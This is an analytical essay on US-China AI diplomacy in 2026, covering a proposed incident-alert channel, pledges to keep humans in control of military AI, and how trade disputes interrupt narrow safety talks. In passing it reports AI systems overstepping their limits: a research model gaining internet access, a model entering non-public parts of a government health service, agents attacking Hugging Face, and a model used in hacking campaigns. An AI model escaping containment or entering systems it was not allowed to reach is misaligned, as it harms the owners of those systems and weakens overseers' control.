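China welcomed its dialogue with the US as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Washington was more guarded. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position makes it hard to create a body for AI like the IAEA, which can pass on a warning between governments that are barely speaking, and without one every AI alert would have to go directly from one rival to the other.

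At the summit, the two countries also planned a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This arrangement could overlap with the AI channel. If an AI system on a naval drone failed near a Chinese ship, an officer might reasonably use the military line, the AI channel or both, and messages sent through both might not match.

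In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. Each government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. But it is not always clear which models are a country's own. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack a hospital, Beijing may not know about the attack, and may not accept that the model is still China's.

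A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The table compares the channel at that point with the three earlier arrangements.

| | Hotline (1963) | Incidents at Sea (1972) | Nuclear accidents (1986) | AI channel (mid-November 2026) |
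|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Whatever a leader thinks important | A dangerous encounter or a planned hazardous exercise | A release that may cross a border and affect safety | A "serious" incident, not defined |
| **Sender and receiver** | Heads of government | Captains, then naval attachés | Named authorities, directly or through the IAEA | The two governments, offices not named |
| **Content** | Free text | Agreed signals, then reports | A list of required facts | Not announced |
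| **Speed** | As fast as staff can send and translate | Signals at once, exercises days ahead | "Forthwith" | Swift, with no deadline |
| **What follows** | Nothing required | A yearly review | Updates and answers to questions | Not announced |

EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for sending and answering an alert, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The Singapore researcher Manoj Harjani told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the plan. That may be its most serious practical weakness, since companies run nearly all the models that could cause an incident.

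Bessent, who runs the Treasury, and He, who oversees economic policy, are the negotiators because the AI talks developed alongside the trade talks. Their selection does not settle who would receive an urgent technical warning at night, and neither office is an obvious place to send one. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommended to Lim and Kok that the governments name contact points and agree on emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents, each of which would fill a gap in the table.

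It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Reuters reported that Bessent, after returning home, called their understanding on humans and military AI one of the trip's major achievements. That understanding does not specify who sends an alert or when.

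### Whether OpenAI would have had to report its September failure

On 20 September, the day Bessent made his proposal, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the end of the pause to 1 October. If the channel had already existed, should Washington have told Beijing about the incident?

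Whether an incident requires a warning depends almost entirely on the trigger. The table applies three possible triggers to the September failure and to two other incidents from 2026. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In July, 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face.

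| Possible trigger | Research model online, September | Australian health statistics, June | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A threat to national security** | Probably not | Doubtful, though the target was a government system | Arguable |
| **Possible harm in the other country** | Only if the model could have reached Chinese systems | No, but Australia would need a warning | Yes, since Chinese developers use the platform |
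| **A model went beyond the limits set for it** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the national security trigger that Washington proposed, the September failure would most likely have stayed private, because OpenAI had stopped its work and limited internet access is not an attack on anyone. A trigger based on possible harm, like the one in the nuclear accident convention, would have led to an argument about what the model could have done with its access. Only a rule about models exceeding their limits would clearly have required an alert. But that rule could also produce many alerts about small failures, and officials who receive them may be slow to read a serious one.

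The Cold War arrangements suggest handling ongoing and contained incidents separately. Incidents that are still going on and may reach the other country could require an immediate alert, as they do under the nuclear convention. Near misses that a laboratory has already contained could wait for a regular meeting of specialists, like the yearly naval reviews. Under this approach, Washington would have needed to call Beijing urgently in September only while the model might still have been active outside OpenAI's systems. Everything else about the incident could have waited until engineers understood it.

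### What a sender fears and a receiver doubts

Beijing would have learned from even a short message about the September failure that an unreleased American model could get past its containment, or that OpenAI's containment was weak. A description of how the model got out would help Chinese laboratories close the same gap, but it might also help Chinese intelligence find a way in. If Chinese companies learned that OpenAI had paused its most advanced work, they would know they had some days to catch up.

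A sender can leave out the model's name, test scores and training method, because the receiver does not need them. The receiver needs to know which of its systems may be affected, what the agent is doing, whether anyone can stop it and how to recognise it. Without the omitted details, there would be little to report about a contained failure like the one in September, which is another reason to leave such cases to a less urgent meeting.

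The receiver has a different worry, that the warning may be a cover story, because a government whose spies had been caught would also claim that "our experiment went wrong". In the balloon affair, China expressed regret on 3 February 2023 and said that the balloon was a civilian weather airship blown off course by the wind, but only after the Pentagon had announced that it was tracking it. American officials were sure that the balloon carried surveillance equipment and did not accept the explanation. Part of it may still have been true, since some officials later came to think that winds had carried a spy balloon off its planned route.

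Some invented numbers can show how much belief a warning deserves. Suppose Chinese engineers find a foreign AI agent inside a power company's network. They think there is a 20 percent chance that it is there by accident and an 80 percent chance that it is part of an attack. They expect Washington to send a warning after 90 percent of real accidents, and to send a false one, as cover, during 30 percent of attacks. If Washington then reports an accident, the chance that the report is true is

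(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43 percent

The warning has roughly doubled the Chinese engineers' estimate of the chance of an accident, but an attack still looks more likely. If the message has to include details that an attacker would be reluctant to provide, so that only 5 percent of attacks come with a convincing false warning, the chance of an accident rises to 82 percent. For example, the sender could list the computers the agent had entered, including those the Chinese had not yet found, and announce the minute when it would shut the agent down. An attacker who did the same would have to give up the attack.

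Silence would also be evidence. With the original numbers, if the engineers find the agent and receive no message, their estimate of the chance of an accident drops from 20 percent to about 3 percent. Without a channel, it would have stayed at 20 percent. A channel that each side expects the other to use can therefore make an unreported accident more dangerous than it would be with no channel.

A government may fail to warn a rival about an accident simply because it doesn't know about it. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A contained failure that hurt nobody, such as OpenAI's in September, might not count as a critical safety incident. China is stricter about critical infrastructure, whose operators have had to report serious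 network incidents within an hour since November 2025. But a Chinese power company can report only that an agent is in its network. The laboratory that lost control of the agent may be in San Francisco and still have two weeks to report the incident to California.

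## Promises to keep humans in control of weapons

An incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, but governments can also promise in advance not to leave certain decisions to machines. This kind of agreement requires no shared research or inspectors. Each government states a limit on how it will use its own weapons, and the other has to trust it to comply.

In June 1998, long before the United States and China discussed AI, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin made a similar promise that their countries would stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other. Neither side could verify this, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes, so the promise gave no protection against a deliberate attack. It might still have helped in an accidental launch, because a missile aimed at the open ocean is less likely to hit a city.

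### What Biden and Xi said in Lima

When Biden and Xi met in Peru on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints this readout beside the main Chinese account, which has the same sentence with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". Both governments therefore confirmed the nuclear promise in public.

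The Americans also reported a sentence about developing military AI prudently. The main Chinese account does not include it, but a close equivalent appears in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued the next day.

The nuclear sentence covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind that decision. The United States had gone further in 2022, when it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. About 60 countries endorsed similar language at a conference in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not.

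When a reporter asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, he said he could not speak for the Chinese (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The narrower wording may be part of the answer. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* notes that, according to earlier reports, Washington had been pushing a reluctant China towards such an agreement. It also notes that Beijing put the line at the end of the main body of its account.

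Sullivan did not think anyone was about to give a machine control of nuclear weapons. He defended the statement by saying "you need to start somewhere". He also acknowledged that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would uphold the agreement.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

The 2026 understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but there is less evidence that both sides agreed to it. The table compares the official accounts.

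| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons, 2024** | Both presidents affirmed the need for human control of the decision | The same |
| **Military AI, 2024** | Both stressed developing it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent from the main account, but in the spokesperson's overview |
| **Military AI, 2026** | Both agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use it | Xi urged both countries to keep AI in general under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

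In 2026, Bessent gave the American account of the understanding on television, and AsiaOne quotes three versions of it. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". A rule about any decision is far stricter than a rule about major ones, and a rule about launching an operation may not apply to what happens afterwards.

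Beijing's account of the meeting does not confirm any of the three. Xinhua reported Xi's call for human control as his own proposal, not as an agreement between the two presidents. Xi had already called for the same thing at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

Trump and Xi could have put the pledge in writing that day, when they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The three presidents repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they did not mention AI.

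Official summaries often leave things out, so the omission is not a denial. Trump's description was also vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Unless Beijing has confirmed the pledge elsewhere, it rests on an American official's description of a conversation, and China could disown it without breaking its word.

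### What counts as "major" and what counts as "involved"

A government could call an action major because of the force it uses, the number of people it may kill or the risk that it will start a wider war. These criteria can give different answers. If a Chinese drone shot down an American one near Taiwan, nobody would die, but the two countries might be at war a week later. A definition based on force or deaths would therefore exempt the small encounters in which a fast machine is most likely to cause trouble. China also regards Taiwan as an internal matter, and might deny that a promise to the United States covers operations there.

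"Involved" has an even wider range of meanings. A person might write the rules that a weapon follows, order it to start, watch it and be able to stop it, or approve each attack. The strictest version requires a person to approve each attack after looking at evidence that did not come from the machine.

The American and Chinese governments already have definitions that would let them keep the promise without changing much. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean a person approving each target. In talks at the United Nations, China has proposed banning only autonomous weapons with several extreme features, including that humans cannot intervene at any point in the mission and cannot stop the weapon once it starts, and few armies would want such a weapon.

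A person who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is literally involved in the decision. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the magazine was right, a human approved every strike but seldom had any basis for refusing one.

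More time helps only if the person uses it to check something. In September 2026 CNN reported a near miss, which CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) retold for Chinese viewers. An American intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and US forces prepared to board the ship. Just before they acted, an officer looked into the report and discovered that AI had helped to write it. People had been involved from the start, but they missed the error until the officer checked where the information came from.

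Seconds can be enough for a person to decide whether to fire if they already know the situation. For example, a captain who has watched an incoming missile on the ship's radar can sensibly approve a shot at it almost at once. But human judgement can also fail. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* misread computer data that correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, and shot it down, killing 290 people.

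### A warning system, a drone swarm and a hacking operation

A missile-warning system that only advises is compatible with every version of the promise, because a person still decides whether to fire. It may also be the most dangerous of the three cases. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was able to judge it a false alarm partly because he distrusted the new system and had his own expectation that a real attack would involve many more missiles.

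Suppose an AI system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years. If officers reject 99 percent of these, they will accept one about every 1,000 years. If they come to trust the system because it is usually right, they may reject only half and accept one every 20 years. In both cases the president would have the final say, but with only minutes to decide and perhaps nothing to check the system's advice against. The 2022 American wording at least addresses this problem by including the actions that inform a decision.

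The time pressure may grow on the Chinese side too. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The Pentagon also believes that China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before incoming missiles land.

Whether a drone swarm complies depends on which of Bessent's sentences applies. If a commander orders 100 drones to destroy the air defences in an area and the drones choose the targets, the operation satisfies the rule about launching, because a human launched it. It breaks a rule that humans must take part in any military decision, unless the original order counts as taking part in all 100 choices. A commander who knew the area well and limited the attack to an hour would have real control over the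 result, while one who sent the same drones to search a city for a week would have very little, although both gave one order.

A promise about military decisions would not clearly bind the civilian spy agencies that run many cyber operations, either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. That is arguably more human involvement than the drone commander provides. The person who approves an operation may also not know whether it will be major. An AI agent sent to copy files from a power company might damage the controls, which the company would experience as an attack whatever the hackers had intended.

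### Whether the promises are worth anything

Critics can fairly say that these promises are easy to make. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, describe the three-way declaration as symbolic. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American group, welcomed its line on nuclear war but told them that "we need much more than rhetoric". The pledges on human control are no firmer. A software update could remove the person from a drone's chain of decisions without changing how the drone looks. To detect this, inspectors would have to study the software and command procedures, which an army would be very reluctant to show a rival.

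A promise that nobody could check has also been broken before. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

Supporters reply that a promise needs no enforcement if neither side wants to break it. A leader who let a machine start a nuclear war would give away the greatest power of the office. Even the Soviet Union, which badly feared a surprise attack that would kill its leaders, seems not to have fully automated its decision to retaliate. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system to order retaliation if Moscow was destroyed. Its designers considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

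Perimeter is evidence that governments want a human in control, but it also suggests that they would keep one without any promise. The promise could still be useful as reassurance, because if each side feared that the other had automated its nuclear forces, both might cut their own decision time to keep up. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that bind nobody and have no direct consequences for the speaker. Such statements can be credible when the speaker has no reason to lie. In the earlier game with standards A and B, a state that announces A will normally adopt A. But in the prisoner's dilemma, honest states and cheats would both promise restraint, so the promise is no evidence of what either will do.

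Other people can also cite a public promise. CCTV recalled the Lima statement in October 2026, almost two years after Biden and Xi made it. An American or Chinese officer who opposes automating a nuclear system can now point to the president's words, which may be more useful than a foreign complaint. But such promises have limits. In January 2022, Russia and the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council affirmed the sentence about nuclear war that Putin endorsed again in Shenzhen. The next month, Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin put its nuclear forces on higher alert.

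### Whether speed makes the pledge part of the competition

Bessent's claim that the pledge has "nothing to do with competition" is most convincing for nuclear weapons. A country with missile submarines can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so it would gain very little by replacing the president with a machine. A country that expected to lose most of its weapons in a first strike would have more reason to hurry, as Moscow did when it built Perimeter.

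In conventional fighting, speed can decide who wins. Suppose the 100 drones have five minutes to attack 100 targets before the defences move. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 15 of them, so the attacker needs seven operators. If each approval takes three seconds, one operator is enough. If the enemy jams the radio link, only drones that choose their own targets can continue. An army can therefore gain an advantage each time it reduces the human role.

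Promises to keep humans in control of weapons are another prisoner's dilemma, with almost no chance of catching a country that cheats. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, describes military AI as a race, and CCTV quotes him on a strategy to win it by building "AI-first" forces in every area of warfare.

Bessent's broadest wording would prohibit weapons that navies have relied on for decades. Since 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor may react too slowly. Chinese warships have similar guns. Neither navy is likely to give them up, so a workable rule would have to exempt at least some defensive weapons, and each government would want the exemption to cover its own weapons.

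Both sides would still benefit if their machines reacted to each other more slowly. Stock exchanges have faced a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 percent, mostly within minutes. An automatic safeguard paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The pause worked because the exchange could impose it on every trader at once, whereas a military commander who pauses alone can't be sure that the enemy's drones have stopped too.

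## How wider disputes interrupt narrow agreements

Four months before Biden and Xi made their promise in Lima about nuclear weapons, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States. It cited US arms sales to Taiwan, which were unrelated to the talks. Governments sometimes stop cooperating on safety to protest or to win a concession. Lawmakers can also forbid such cooperation, and accusations of theft can make officials unwilling to meet.

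### Suspending one thing to protest about another

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Three days later China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact with the United States, including regular meetings on military safety at sea that dated from 1998, cooperation against drug trafficking, and talks on climate change. President Biden had no authority to stop the trip, and had said publicly that the American military thought it was a bad idea.

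The climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, but the military and drug contacts resumed only after their next summit, in November 2023. The drug contacts show that linking narrow talks to wider disputes sometimes works. In return for China resuming them, the United States lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensics institute that it had blacklisted in 2020 over abuses of Uyghurs. American officials badly wanted Chinese help against fentanyl and similar drugs, which were killing about 70,000 Americans a year.

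The nuclear consultations were shorter. Officials met in November 2023, for the first time in almost five years, and China suspended the talks the following July before a second round. A State Department spokesman complained that China was following Russia's example by refusing to discuss arms control during other disputes. The two presidents still made the Lima promise, perhaps because leaders want an agreement to announce at a summit.

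A small calculation shows when this tactic makes sense. Let *C* be the value of the concession a government wants, *p* the extra chance of getting it by suspending cooperation, and *L* what the government loses from the suspension. Leaving aside any wish to express anger, suspension is worthwhile if

*pC* > *L*

Suppose ending American chip controls is worth 100 to China and a set of safety talks is worth 1. China should suspend the talks if doing so raises the chance that the controls end by more than 1 percentage point. If the talks are worth 20, suspending them must raise that chance by more than 20 points.

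The chance of a concession depends mostly on how much the other government wants the cooperation. A safety agreement that only Washington values gives Beijing leverage it can use with little loss to itself. If both governments value the agreement highly, Beijing still has leverage, but using it would also harm Beijing.

### The Geneva talks and the complaint about chips

The first American and Chinese government talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Yang brought officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, among others. But Beijing had put an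 America specialist in charge, which suggests that it saw the meeting as part of its wider relationship with the United States.

American officials had said beforehand that their controls on technology were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegation objected to the controls anyway, and the American delegation raised China's misuse of AI. On the same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including a 50 percent tariff on semiconductors, double the previous rate.

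China's complaint was partly a bargaining position, but Beijing could fairly ask why it should help make AI safer while Washington was trying to stop Chinese companies from building it. The United States answers that the controls are also a safety measure, because they keep powerful systems away from a rival's army. The delegations could not have settled that argument by discussing how to test a model.

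The two governments never held a second round of talks under Biden. The dispute over chips may have been the reason, but the American election was less than six months away, and neither side had committed to another date, so the talks could end without a cancellation.

### A law against working together

A legal ban on cooperation is harder to reverse than a suspension, which a president can lift at the next summit. In April 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. Frank Wolf, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, wrote the restriction because of concerns about spying and human rights. Congress has continued to renew it in spending laws long after Wolf retired.

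The restriction also applied to the White House science office. In May 2011 the office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials, and Congress's auditors ruled that the spending broke the law. The Justice Department disagreed because it thought Congress could not stop the president's advisers from conducting diplomacy.

Officials can also apply such a law more strictly than its text requires. In 2013 a NASA centre in California turned Chinese researchers away from a conference on planets around other stars. Some American astronomers threatened a boycott, and Wolf pointed out that the law covered only bilateral activities. NASA then let the researchers apply again.

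Later versions of the Wolf Amendment, which restricts NASA's cooperation with China, allow an exception if NASA certifies to Congress that an activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology. This exception can sometimes allow cooperation on safety. In early 2021, when a Chinese spacecraft joined American ones in orbit around Mars, the two space agencies exchanged orbital data to avoid a collision. Engineers could use the data to predict where each spacecraft would be, but could learn almost nothing from it about how to build one.

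Congress could do the same to AI cooperation. The yearly bill that funds NASA also funds the Commerce Department, which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American body that tested Kimi K3. Lawmakers who disliked the center's contacts with China would only need to add its name to the clause.

### When the partner looks like a thief

Accusations of theft damage technical cooperation more than most disputes do, because they concern the cooperation itself. An engineer who visits a laboratory to discuss safety could also be collecting secrets. The Cox Report alleged that China used contacts with American weapons scientists in this way.

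Civil nuclear power is a more recent case. In a history of the two countries' nuclear relations for The Foreign Service Journal, Pan describes how the United States helped China set up its nuclear safety regulator from 1981 and later sold China reactors. In 2015 TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, agreed to build an advanced reactor with a Chinese state firm. But the US Justice Department also accused Chinese hackers of breaking into the systems of Westinghouse, a reactor maker, while it was negotiating a legal transfer of technology. In 2018 the United States heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China, citing theft and possible military use, and the TerraPower project ended.

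Pan wants cautious cooperation to resume and stresses that China acquired much of the technology legally. That may be true, but it doesn't make the American fear foolish. American officials also worried that China would use floating nuclear plants to support its forces in the South China Sea, which would have concerned them even if China had paid for every design.

Some of the earlier help now gives Beijing leverage. American experts advised China on its export controls in the 1990s, to stop it from selling nuclear equipment to countries such as Pakistan. Pan notes that Beijing now uses the same system to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths.

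In AI, the main accusation is that Chinese companies copy American models by distillation. This dispute was on the September 2026 summit's agenda from the start. Asia Times expected frontier-model risks and intellectual property protection to be the leading topics, and Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, placed theft alongside the risks of open models.

Distillation is especially awkward for joint testing because a company copying a model and a safety tester both send it many questions and record the answers. The American developer could limit the number of questions or withhold the model's reasoning, but this would make the test less thorough. A Chinese tester who had a good reason to ask for more access could still appear to be trying to copy the model.

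### The AI dialogue inside the trade talks

The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 developed alongside negotiations over tariffs and minerals. In Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold talks (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

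When Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, the most urgent issue was a trade truce due to expire on 10 November. The truce had capped American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 percent, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Washington also wanted a larger supply of rare-earth magnets. Xinhua's report on the day's talks mentions AI only in its last sentence.

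An American official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent was a natural choice because he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, were "the point guys on China". Washington had therefore chosen its negotiator for his work on the rival country rather than on AI, much as Beijing did for Geneva.

The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. But on 16 November, as Trump set off for Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. Data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences for advanced chips, because Washington thinks they might divert the chips to China.

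In Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. If that is right, the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue for the United States, also helped write the restriction that China most objected to that week.

There is a good case for seeing all this as linkage, since the same officials handle both subjects and either side can easily trade one for the other. China's foreign ministry also called the chip rule "economic coercion" that went against "common understandings between the two countries" (PTI's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*, 2026). The AI dialogue is one of the understandings the two leaders had reached. After the May summit, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged that Beijing was trying to forestall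 new tariffs and export controls (CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*). On that view, Beijing could value the AI talks mainly as a way to keep Washington friendly.

The timing of the rule could also reflect linkage by the United States. Reuters observes that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before meeting Xi. But domestic politics explains the timing at least as well. American agencies had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, since 2024 as part of an inquiry into chips diverted to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The Commerce Department was under pressure to show that it was enforcing its export controls.

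The case that AI talks can be kept separate from wider disputes is that China retaliated elsewhere or not at all. In August it tightened export controls on drones, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasures list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). The AI talks still went ahead about six weeks later. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for consultation, but its statement, as quoted in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), did not mention the AI dialogue. Two days later Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety. Washington, too, had kept chip controls out of its proposal for an incident channel.

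However, China may have been protecting its relationship with Trump rather than the AI dialogue. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that "Trump is Xi's best option" (*Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). She said Chinese officials blame divisions within his administration for the new controls, which gives them a reason to stay close to the president. If she is right, linkage has so far helped the dialogue, which survived because it belonged to a larger package that Beijing wanted to keep.

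Events up to early December cannot show which of these explanations is right, because the wider relationship has held. The trade truce is a better test. It expires less than a month after Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An extension would reveal very little. If the truce collapses and the AI talks continue, that will be strong evidence that the talks are separate from the wider relationship. If both collapse, the talks probably depended on the truce.

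Success might also make the dialogue more tempting to use as leverage. As of late 2026, the incident channel has no published rules, so China could gain little by threatening to close it. The threat would carry more weight if American officials came to rely on the channel's warnings.

### Cooperation that continued

The International Space Station shows that cooperation can survive a serious dispute. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. Only Russian spacecraft could then carry astronauts there, and Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, suggested that the Americans use a trampoline instead. The flights continued, and the United States kept paying tens of millions of dollars a seat.

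After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency, asked who would stop the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. But Russia brought the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei home in March as planned. In July, NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's crew members, and Russia later committed to taking part in the station until 2028.

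Each side needed the other's equipment. Russian engines raised the station's orbit, while the American section supplied much of the electricity and the gyroscopes that keep the station pointing the right way. Russia also had no other station for its cosmonauts. Russia's loss from leaving (*L* in the notation above) would have been very large and almost immediate.

The European Space Agency had planned to launch the ExoMars rover with Russia in September 2022, but suspended the partnership three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The suspension delayed the rover by years, but no crew in orbit depended on the mission for supplies.

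American and Chinese nuclear specialists also finished some joint work during wider disputes. China had supplied several countries with small research reactors fueled by highly enriched uranium, which a terrorist group could use in a simple bomb. In 2009 the two governments agreed to convert the reactors to safer fuel. The United States would pay $1.7 million and build a test facility in China, and China would pay for the conversions, according to Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress in *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*.

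The United States and China converted a reactor in Ghana in 2017 and one in Nigeria in 2018. The safer fuel produces fewer neutrons for experiments, so the engineers could not simply swap it in. In Nigeria they cut the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, from 90 to 13 percent and put almost ten times as much uranium in the core to compensate. The Nigerian reactor started up on 2 November, three weeks after Washington restricted civil nuclear exports to China.

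The joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing is only a partial success, because the rivalry stopped official work such as training. The Track II dialogue has continued, with several meetings since 2018, but exchanging views is much more limited cooperation than training guards together. In July 2026, experts met at the centre to discuss AI for detecting intruders, security for new kinds of reactor, and how to discourage attacks on nuclear plants, according to NTI, which helped to organise the meeting. A Chinese state body runs the centre and co-hosted the meeting, so Beijing evidently wanted the contact to continue.

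### Whether the survivors had anything in common

When narrow agreements survive wider disputes, their supporters tend to credit four features: mutual dependence, low publicity, control by specialist agencies, and a fixed schedule of meetings. The table compares seven cases, and its ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Mutual dependence | Low publicity | Specialist agencies | Fixed schedule | Outcome |
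|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Space Station, 2014 and 2022** | Strong | No | Yes | Yes | Continued |
| **Soviet–American naval reviews, 1979–85** | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | Continued |
| **Reactor conversions, 2017–18** | Some | Yes | Yes | Project plan | Finished in Ghana and Nigeria |
| **Nuclear security centre, after 2016** | Weak | Yes | Yes | Partly | Official work stopped, experts still meet |
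| **US–China talks on safety at sea, 2022** | Weak | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Cancelled, resumed in 2024 |
| **US–China climate talks, 2022** | Weak | No | Partly | No | Suspended for about three months |
| **US–China AI dialogue, 2026** | Weak | No | No | Promised | Survived the November chip rule |

The talks on safety at sea are the most awkward case for this list. Beijing cancelled them even though naval officers ran them on a regular schedule with little publicity, much as Soviet and American officers ran the yearly reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The difference was probably that both Cold War fleets needed the rules, whereas China thought the rules mainly protected American patrols near its coast.

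Dependence is also different from facing a shared danger. Both countries suffer from climate change, but a three-month pause in the talks would make no noticeable difference to the weather in either. By contrast, a government that leaves the Space Station has a problem the same day. Most AI safety cooperation is closer to the climate case, because its benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that may never happen.

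But these features may only mark matters that nobody wanted to fight over. That is quite plausible for the reactor conversions, because neither Washington nor Beijing had much to gain from keeping bomb-grade uranium in a Nigerian university town, and cancelling a project that few people had heard of would have been a weak signal. Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress also set out to describe a success. Nobody has a full list of quiet technical projects that failed, and outsiders would easily miss such failures.

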